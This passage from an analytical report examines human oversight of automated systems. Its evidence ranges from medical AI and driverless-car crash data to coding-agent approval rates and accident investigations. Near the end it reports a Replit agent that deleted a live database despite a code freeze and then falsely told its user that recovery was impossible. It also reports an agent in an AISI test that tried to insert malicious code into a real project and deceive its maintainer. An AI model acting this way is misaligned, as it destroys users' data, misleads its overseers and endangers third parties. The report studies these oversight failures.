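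In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI software in late 2021. Once introduced, the software was on for some days and off for others. The detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors were all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

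The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but a before-and-after study can't separate the AI's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with AI. The doctors were therefore busier and may have been seeing different patients. Adjusting for age, sex and reason for referral didn't remove the drop, but the records gave no referral reason for more than a third of patients. They also didn't show how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, so the study can't rule out hurried examinations as a cause.

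Regression to the mean may also have contributed. The rate fell by 12.1 percentage points at the centre where it was initially highest, at 39.7%, and a more ordinary result would tend to follow an unusually good three months anyway.

The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% without AI in the same period but lower than the 28.4% before the software arrived. An earlier trial had found that this software raises detection by about a fifth. If it did so here, the rate in these examinations would have been about 21% without AI, close to the 22.4% observed on the days without it. So something seems to have lowered the underlying rate on both kinds of day, possibly less careful searching or patients with fewer adenomas.

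If the cause was less careful searching, many randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI. These trials often compare examinations using AI with examinations without it by doctors who use AI on other days. Budzyń and colleagues point out that such doctors may perform worse without AI than they did before they started using it.

It is also uncertain whether patients were harmed. The number of advanced adenomas found, which are the most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. Doctors found six cancers before the AI was introduced and eight after. The missing adenomas therefore seem to have been mostly less dangerous ones, though these numbers are too small to rule out a drop in detection of the dangerous ones.

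Three months also seems too short for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. That would be closer to complacency than to deskilling, and it might be easier to reverse.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the change "skill reallocation" in their reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They suggested that doctors may have moved their attention from spotting adenomas to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the colon. This is possible, but the original study didn't measure those other parts, and detection with AI hadn't risen above its old level. Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori answered the letters by describing their study as hypothesis-generating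 and calling for rigorous trials.

A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

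| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI than before it. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish study's estimate of 31% lower odds is outside that interval, but its own interval (11% to 47% lower) overlaps with it.

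Both results could be correct. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. The Norwegian study also ignored polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in how often doctors found them. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden some harm caused by the AI.

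That last problem also affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after the software arrived. There is even some evidence that AI helps people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked at six doctors and found that those trained with AI later did better on measures of quality, though six is a very small sample.

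On this evidence, a temporary drop in attention is more likely than a lasting loss of skill. None of these studies shows what happens to doctors who work with AI every day for a decade, or who trained with it from the start. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without it. The AI didn't measurably help the experienced doctors in Norway, so patients of doctors like them would lose little from such practice.

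### The stethoscope that doctors stopped using

In MASAI, the software scored every examination before a radiologist opened it. Other designs rely on people choosing to use the AI. TRICORDER, a British trial, tested a stethoscope that records heart sounds and electrical signals for 15 seconds. Three algorithms then check the recording for signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and valve disease. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 96 general practices to receive the device and training, and 109 to carry on as before.

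After 12 months, the practices with the AI stethoscope had diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Under the trial's protocol, clinicians used the device at their own discretion. According to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently after 12 months. Mihir Kelshiker, one of the trial's leaders, explained in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* (Medcalf) that the device added steps and did not fit well with electronic health records. False alarms may also have discouraged doctors, since two-thirds of the people it flagged for heart failure did not have it.

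News reports in 2025 had given a very different impression, because they were based on a conference presentation that compared people examined with the device to similar patients at the other practices. Heart failure diagnoses were 2.33 times as common among those examined, atrial fibrillation 3.45 times and valve disease 1.92 times. StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), by the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, explains that this is no longer randomised evidence, because doctors chose whom to examine. They presumably used the device more often when they suspected heart trouble. The researchers could also trace the records of only about half of those examined.

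The trial doesn't prove that the device is useless either. Doctors recorded 12,725 examinations among 701,933 registered patients, or fewer than 2 per 100 patients. If the device made a heart failure diagnosis 2.33 times as likely, and the patients examined had an average risk, total diagnoses would have risen by only about 2.4%, an effect the trial could easily have missed. But a health service deciding whether to provide the stethoscopes needs the result for whole practices, including the doctors who don't use them.

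The same could happen to a human oversight role. A company might give someone the authority to check an AI agent's actions, but if each check takes extra steps in a separate system, the checks may stop within a year. An organisation can detect this by counting the checks.

### Harm too rare for a trial

Laboratory experiments with planted errors measure the catch rate, while trials come closer to measuring the residual harm rate. Their results can differ without contradicting each other. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, but Sánchez notes that the software made errors far more often there than software in clinical use does. Patients could therefore be better off even if radiologists in a clinic are just as easy to mislead. A trial measures the total result but seldom shows which errors people caught.

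That total is informative only about fairly common harms. If a new division of work doubled the rate of some fatal error from one to two per 100,000 patients, a trial would need about 2.4 million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The two groups together would be about 45 times the size of MASAI. If none of the roughly 53,000 women in MASAI's AI group had suffered a particular kind of harm, the true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000. Sánchez adds that researchers usually make trials large enough to detect benefits, but seldom large enough to detect harm.

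Enrolling more patients in a trial doesn't help much in detecting failures that affect everyone at once. If a faulty update made screening software give every scan a low score, thousands of women could lose their second reader on the same day. A trial of one software version in one programme offers few chances to see such a failure. Researchers also try to prevent these failures. In Aberdeen, they postponed changes to the mammography machines during the study because earlier work had suggested that such changes could affect the AI.

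An old coding error in the computer system kept the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, from reaching the AI. They still received the usual care because two people read every scan, whether or not the AI did. In a programme where the AI replaces the second reader, the same error could leave thousands of scans with only one reading. Such a programme needs a rule for scans without an AI result, and the safest rule is to send them to two radiologists.

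## Crash, injury and usage records from deployed systems

Records from systems already in use can cover far more activity than a trial. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had driven 271.3 million miles, enough to compare rates of serious injury directly. But nobody assigned taxis, warehouse robots or coding agents to their work at random, so a difference in harm may have little to do with how the work was divided.

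### Taxis without a driver

A partially automated car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over at any moment. In a driverless taxi, the software does all the driving within a limited area, and nobody in the car supervises it. Waymo publishes its taxis' crash rates next to an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
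|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The first row amounts to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because its cars haven't yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

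Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where the taxis operate, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since crashes are more common in dense areas. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes because the mileage figure includes both cars' miles, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. They also raise the injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

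The choice of human benchmark and the correction for unreported crashes both affect the result. The human benchmark for injury crashes ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate varies only between 0.52 and 0.86. If the Phoenix benchmark were applied everywhere, without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's injury rate would still be about half the human rate.

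Newer cars don't explain much of the gap either. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent models. The gap also seems unlikely to come from driverless taxis having no driver to injure and sometimes no passengers, because their airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes were down by as much as injury crashes. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the comparison shows that the taxis are safer than existing traffic, though they may not be safer than a sober, attentive driver.

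The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police. The second reduction was only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, though the sample there was small.

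The IIHS researchers spent much of their effort making the two sets of records comparable. Companies had reported 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, but the researchers estimated that a person would probably have reported only 22% of them. Comparing the raw count with police records would have made driverless cars look several times more dangerous than they were.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage but other companies do not, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Cruise, which was involved in 50 police-reportable crashes, or Zoox, which was involved in 10. A company with a poor record has less reason to publish its mileage, so Waymo's results may make driverless cars in general look safer than they are.

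The taxis can also request information from remote staff in unusual situations, and Waymo says this is part of why it has been able to expand safely. The crash rates describe the software and the remote staff together, so they can't show how well the cars would do without that help.

### Cars that a person has to watch

The evidence for partial automation is much weaker. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) compared police-reported crash rates for Nissan and BMW cars with different equipment. On freeways, Nissan Rogues with partial automation ran into the vehicle in front 26% less often than Rogues with only automatic emergency braking, which brakes when the driver fails to. The 95% confidence interval ranged from no difference to a 45% reduction.

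On roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely use partial automation, the difference was larger, at 43%. A system can't prevent crashes while it is off, so something else about these cars or their owners probably explains at least part of the gap. A similar gap in crashes where the car left its lane was wider in the dark than in daylight, so headlights may have contributed to it.

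BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes on freeways than BMWs with only lane departure prevention, which steers briefly when the car drifts, but the confidence interval ran from 32% fewer to 17% more. In a 2021 analysis by the Highway Loss Data Institute, insurance claims for the same Nissan and BMW models also did not drop further when partial automation was added to the other safety systems. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" in IIHS (2024).

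A modest benefit could still have gone undetected. Cicchino didn't know when drivers had the systems on, and in another study, drivers used Volvo's system for only 8% to 20% of their freeway miles on average. Partial automation might help with only about 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States, based on the type of crash and the type of road. The cars were also early designs. The automation may also keep a steadier following distance while the driver pays less attention, in which case crash totals would show only the net effect.

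Emergency braking reverses the roles used in partial automation. The person drives and the machine monitors for mistakes, which is the arrangement Fitts and colleagues preferred in 1951. Rogues with emergency braking had about half the rear-end crash rate of Rogues without it. This was the clearest success in these cars, although part of the advantage over partial automation comes from emergency braking having arrived first, since partial automation can only prevent crashes that emergency braking would have missed.

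Comparing crash rates across different kinds of road can make a system appear to reduce crashes when it has no effect. According to Cicchino, interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in the United States in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. A system that had no effect on safety and was used only on interstates would therefore show 68% fewer crashes per mile than driving on other roads. Cicchino cites work by Noah Goodall, who adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for freeway driving and found a smaller gap between driving with and without Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, than the company had reported.

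These records don't show that a car is safer with no supervisor than with a bored one, partly because they cover mostly different kinds of road. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, while partial automation is mainly for freeways. Waymo's cars also carry expensive sensors and operate only where the company has decided they can cope, whereas a 2018 Nissan would soon crash with nobody watching the road.

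A better comparison would be the same Waymo car with and without a person supervising it. IIHS counted 25 police-reportable Waymo crashes under supervision and 64 without, but comparing crash rates would also require the number of miles driven under supervision. Even then, companies tend to put supervisors in cars that run new software or enter new cities, which could by itself make supervised cars crash more often. Supervisors can fail, as in the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, but nobody can calculate from such a case how many crashes supervisors prevent.

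### Robots and warehouse injuries

Warehouse automation can harm the people who do the remaining work, even if the machines make no errors. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found 40% fewer severe injuries in warehouses with robots than in those without, but 77% more non-severe ones. The data covered more than 140 US Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

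A severe injury, such as a broken bone, is one that makes someone miss work. A non-severe injury, such as a sprain or repetitive strain, may lead to lighter duties but no missed work. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) explains that robots took over heavy lifting and long walks, which reduced people's exposure to physical hazards. The workers who remained did a narrower range of tasks at a faster pace. The long walks had probably given people's arms and backs a break from picking up items.

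The researchers attribute the extra minor injuries at least partly to this faster pace. The increase was especially sharp in busy periods such as Amazon Prime Day. In thousands of online posts they analysed, workers at robotic sites described the job as less physically exhausting but far more repetitive, and some said they "zone out". Some reported targets two or three times as high as at traditional sites. Carrier Management (2020), summarising an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, gives a larger difference: about 100 items an hour at traditional warehouses and up to 400 at robotic ones.

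Whether the robots reduced total injuries depends on how common severe and minor injuries were in the traditional warehouses. A 40% fall in severe injuries outweighs a 77% rise in minor ones only if those warehouses had nearly two severe injuries for every minor one. If the two were equally common, total injuries would rise by about 18%. Someone who considers a severe injury at least twice as bad as a minor one could still prefer the robots in that case.

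Reveal found that serious injuries were 50% more common at Amazon's robotic warehouses between 2016 and 2019, Engadget reported. This finding and the study's could both be right because they define serious injuries differently. According to an extract in the AI Incident Database, Reveal counted an injury as serious if it led to days off or job restrictions, which would include many injuries that Burtch and colleagues called non-severe.

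Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable injuries and of injuries that led to lost working time. This is hard to reconcile with a large rise in minor injuries, unless conditions had changed since 2020 or the sites differed in other ways. The figures are also Amazon's own, and a report by the US Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, accuses the company of manipulating its injury data to make its warehouses look safer than they are.

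An employer can lower the recorded severity of an injury without falsifying anything, because a worker with a bad back counts as severely injured if sent home but not if given a desk job. If sites with robots were better at finding light duties for injured workers, recorded severe injuries would fall and minor ones would rise even if workers' health stayed the same. But this could explain the whole pattern only if severe injuries had initially been nearly twice as common as minor ones. The evidence on busy periods also suggests that the pace of work has a real effect on injuries.

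If each worker handled twice as many items, 77% more minor injuries per worker would mean about 11% fewer per item shipped. A company that tracked only injuries per item could report an improvement while its employees were getting hurt more often.

### How often people approve what an agent does

Coding agents log what their users do, so the agents' developers can study oversight on a very large scale. Under its original default settings, Anthropic's Claude Code asked for permission before each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users could switch approval off or interrupt the agent while it worked.

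Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users relied less on approval as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

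Anthropic infers that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but other explanations are less reassuring. Users who have switched off approval can no longer reject an action beforehand, so some interruptions may replace rejections. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The Decoder was less impressed by the change, noting that experienced users give the AI more freedom but do not intervene much more often.

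In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't show how many harmful actions people stopped in time. The people who reached 750 sessions were also a select group, because those who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it much earlier.

Anthropic studied agents that companies build on its models and found that people were involved in some way in 87% of the simplest actions and 67% of the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. About 8,000 actions, or 0.8% of a sample of nearly a million, seemed irreversible.

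Outside data also show little supervision of long runs, partly because of how a turn was defined. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* used records from companies that run Claude Code and classed supervision as low in 9% of shorter turns and 83% of the longest. But a turn ended when a person typed something, so a very long turn was almost bound to contain little human activity. The data also couldn't distinguish stopping an agent from giving it more information. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset of real coding sessions from 707 software projects, may help with this because it separates corrections, rejections and reports that the agent's work is broken.

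### When almost every request gets a yes

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That could mean the agent rarely asks to do anything dangerous, or that users have stopped reading the requests.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are harmful. A perfect checker rejects those 30 and approves the rest, for an approval rate of 97%. A checker who rejects 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but lets through about 29 of the harmful ones. If only one of the 1,000 requests is harmful, the random checker lets through at most one. The approval rate is the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to work out what share of harmful requests a checker catches or how much harm results.

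The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, so they were willing to say no. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and a plan is easier to judge than a line of code. The 97% figure also covers only the requests that users still saw. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval bypassed, and nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking.

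To measure the catch rate, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the study replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, much like the decline in the complacency experiments.

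Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. The classifier blocked 89% of them. Adding a human check would have helped very little, since people caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (about 5%). People caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, so the ones it missed seem to have been harder for people too.

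The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and most still missed an obvious danger. Anthropic has a commercial interest in letting its agent run longer, but only a very large error would reverse a gap between 14% and 89%.

Its data from real use are less convincing. Among sessions that its safety system flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so they may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the system flagged. If it flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's percentage would be lower even if auto mode prevented no harm.

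In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. The user now mainly sets the task and handles exceptions, such as when the classifier blocks three actions in a row. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to systems in use.

Independent research suggests that even careful people sometimes check an agent's work poorly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying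 practices approved actions this way more often, perhaps because the heaviest users hear of more incidents and face more requests.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. The paper recommends that permission requests state whether the user could undo the action, so that people can save their attention for the few actions they can't reverse.

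*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what would happen. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script permits whatever code the script contains.

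The 80 cases are 28% of the reports, but this share alone is not strong evidence against automatic approval. If people used automatic approval about a quarter of the time, as they do in Claude Code, it would account for a similar share of reports even if manual approval prevented nothing. This comparison is rough because the reports also cover other agents, and people may be more likely to report some kinds of damage than others. A proper estimate would require the amount of work done in each mode, just as calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven.

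### Working out the cause

A large difference is harder to attribute to hidden factors than a small one. To explain all of Waymo's result, factors unrelated to how the taxis drive would have to make the human driving in the benchmark more than five times as dangerous as Waymo's. Slightly better headlights or more cautious owners might explain the 26% difference between Nissans.

Even when a new system clearly caused a change in safety, the division of work may not be the reason. Amazon's robotic sites had both robots and higher targets, and a company could keep the robots while lowering the targets or rotating people between tasks. If the faster pace caused the extra injuries, these changes would prevent many of them and keep the reduction in severe ones. The study can't show how many, because it didn't compare robotic sites that had deliberately set different paces.

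Organisations could learn more by introducing such changes in a random order. Amazon could lower targets at some robotic sites a few months before others. A developer changing an agent's default approval mode could switch a random half of its users first, then check a random sample of all sessions, flagged or not, for serious harm. The comparison between the two halves would remain fair even if some users changed the setting back.

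## What accident investigations found

Crash and usage records can show how often things go wrong, but they seldom show what each person could see or how long they had to act. Accident investigators work this out from recordings, documents and interviews. The four cases below involve a test car, an airliner and two AI agents. In each, avoiding harm came to depend on whether a person could stop a machine's mistake.

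### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an operator was sitting behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had data from the car and video from a camera facing the operator. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

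| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises the danger and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
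| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The operator's job was to watch the road and the software, keep her hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet. But she was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving.

The software discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them. As in the plants Bainbridge described, the operator had to do the task that the designers hadn't automated.

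Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms would otherwise have made the car brake hard. The operator was supposed to act during that second, in which the car travelled about 19 metres, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. If a crash was unavoidable, the software would not brake hard to make it less severe.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking in time. That estimate may be too high, because Uber expected its operators to step in only when a collision was imminent. An ordinary driver can brake as soon as they see a pedestrian, but an attentive operator might have spent part of those seconds waiting to see whether the car would brake by itself.

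The car also had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled them whenever its software was driving and relied on a person to monitor for mistakes. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands from the two systems. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the woman's movements, the car would have avoided her in 17 with Volvo's system on and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but a British test with a crash dummy also found that the car would stop in time or slow down considerably.

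Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to one person, because a new tablet made recording easier and using one person per car let the company run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do. In Skitka's experiment, pairs noticed no more of the events that the automation missed than people working alone did, so a second operator might not have spotted the woman sooner. But a colleague in the next seat would probably have deterred the operator from streaming a television show for 40 minutes.

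Uber could have discovered the phone use from its camera recordings, but supervisors rarely reviewed them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving and had received an award for her performance.

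When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It removed the one-second delay and changed the software to account for pedestrians anywhere. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. According to Uber's own simulation, the updated software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle other hazards, because the engineers knew about this crash when they made the changes.

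### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the Tempe operator, who knew what she was supposed to monitor, most 737 MAX pilots didn't know that the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) existed. This software pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. False readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

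Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and correct it immediately. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). But one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". CBS News reports that the test took place in 2012 and that the result appeared in six internal reports, but that Boeing never told the FAA or its customers.

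Boeing rated the failure as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", partly because it assumed a four-second pilot response, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. The rating determined how strict the safety requirements were, so overestimating the pilots led to a lower safety standard for the aircraft.

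Boeing tested the failure with pilots in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the unwanted movement, according to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). When the sensor failed in flight, the captain's control column also shook to warn of a stall, and other alerts warned that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first.

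Three crews faced this combination, and each responded differently. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same aircraft landed safely after a third pilot on the flight deck told them to flip two switches that cut power to the system MCAS was using. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, notes that the captain recorded the warnings in the maintenance log but not the use of the switches. The next crew therefore did not know that the switches had worked. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before they lost control.

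Nine days after that crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told pilots to use the switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew knew about the failure and discussed the switches, and flight data suggest that they used them. But the nose was still trimmed downwards, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The data suggest that they then turned the power back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again and the plane crashed.

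Boeing had already built a version of MCAS that was easier for pilots to handle. On the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, MCAS used at least two sensors, moved only once per activation and had limited force, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the controls. The 737 MAX version relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly, and in 2016 Boeing increased its maximum movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Pilots were the backup on both aircraft, but a failure on the tanker would have been milder and simpler to stop.

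The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash. By September 2020 the agency had tentatively approved several design changes, as Fortune (2020) reported. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop reliable ways to check assumptions about how pilots respond. Organisations that rely on people to stop an AI agent could similarly stage a realistic failure, with all its distractions, and time how long ordinary users take to respond.

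### A coding agent and a live database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app with an AI coding agent from Replit when the agent deleted the app's database of business contacts. The app, the database and the agent were all on Replit's platform, according to the Spanish university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Much of the public evidence comes from social media posts by Lemkin and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, so this case is less well documented than the crashes.

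Lemkin had asked for a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, but the agent's permissions did not enforce it. Even during development work, the agent had permission to alter the production database, which held the live data. Lemkin was responsible for overseeing the agent, while Replit controlled the technical barrier that could have stopped it.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back. Fortune (2025) reported that this was wrong and that he recovered the data himself. The Stack criticised him for believing the agent so readily. The criticism is partly fair, but a user in a crisis is likely to ask the tool that's already open. Recovery instructions would be safer on a separate page that the agent didn't write.

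Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible, in posts that LatestLY (2025) reproduced. Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system, and worked on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. NDTV (2025) reported that Masad also promised a postmortem. Separating the databases protects live data even if the user is tired or the agent ignores an instruction. It doesn't help when an agent needs live data to do its job, because someone still has to decide which actions need approval.

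### A test that reached a real project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It had given them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, tried to get malicious code into a real software project and to deceive its maintainer, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

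The maintainer had no role in AISI's test. AISI had no live monitoring designed to catch such behaviour, and its security team noticed only when general monitoring flagged unusual network traffic, up to three days after the unsanctioned activity began. Once alerted, staff stopped the tests within about an hour. Until then, the last safeguard was the attention of someone outside AISI. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance".

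The maintainer had one advantage over the Tempe operator. A software project normally leaves out new code until a maintainer accepts it, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The car was at level 6 because it kept going unless the operator acted.

AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. Such an instruction might have helped, but Replit's agent ignored a plain instruction to change nothing. AISI also couldn't say how strongly the agent believed it was in a fictional test. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why the model pursued the attack. AISI is now tightening its control of internet access and adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

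### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. The operator is easy to blame because they were present when the system failed, while many people may have made the decisions that led to the failure years earlier.

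One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009. French investigators concluded that the sequence of failure messages had not allowed the crew to diagnose the problem quickly, and the NTSB compares this with the 737 MAX. In a smaller example, most of the staff interviewed at the Israeli cheese factory blamed an operator who had no better option than to press the button.

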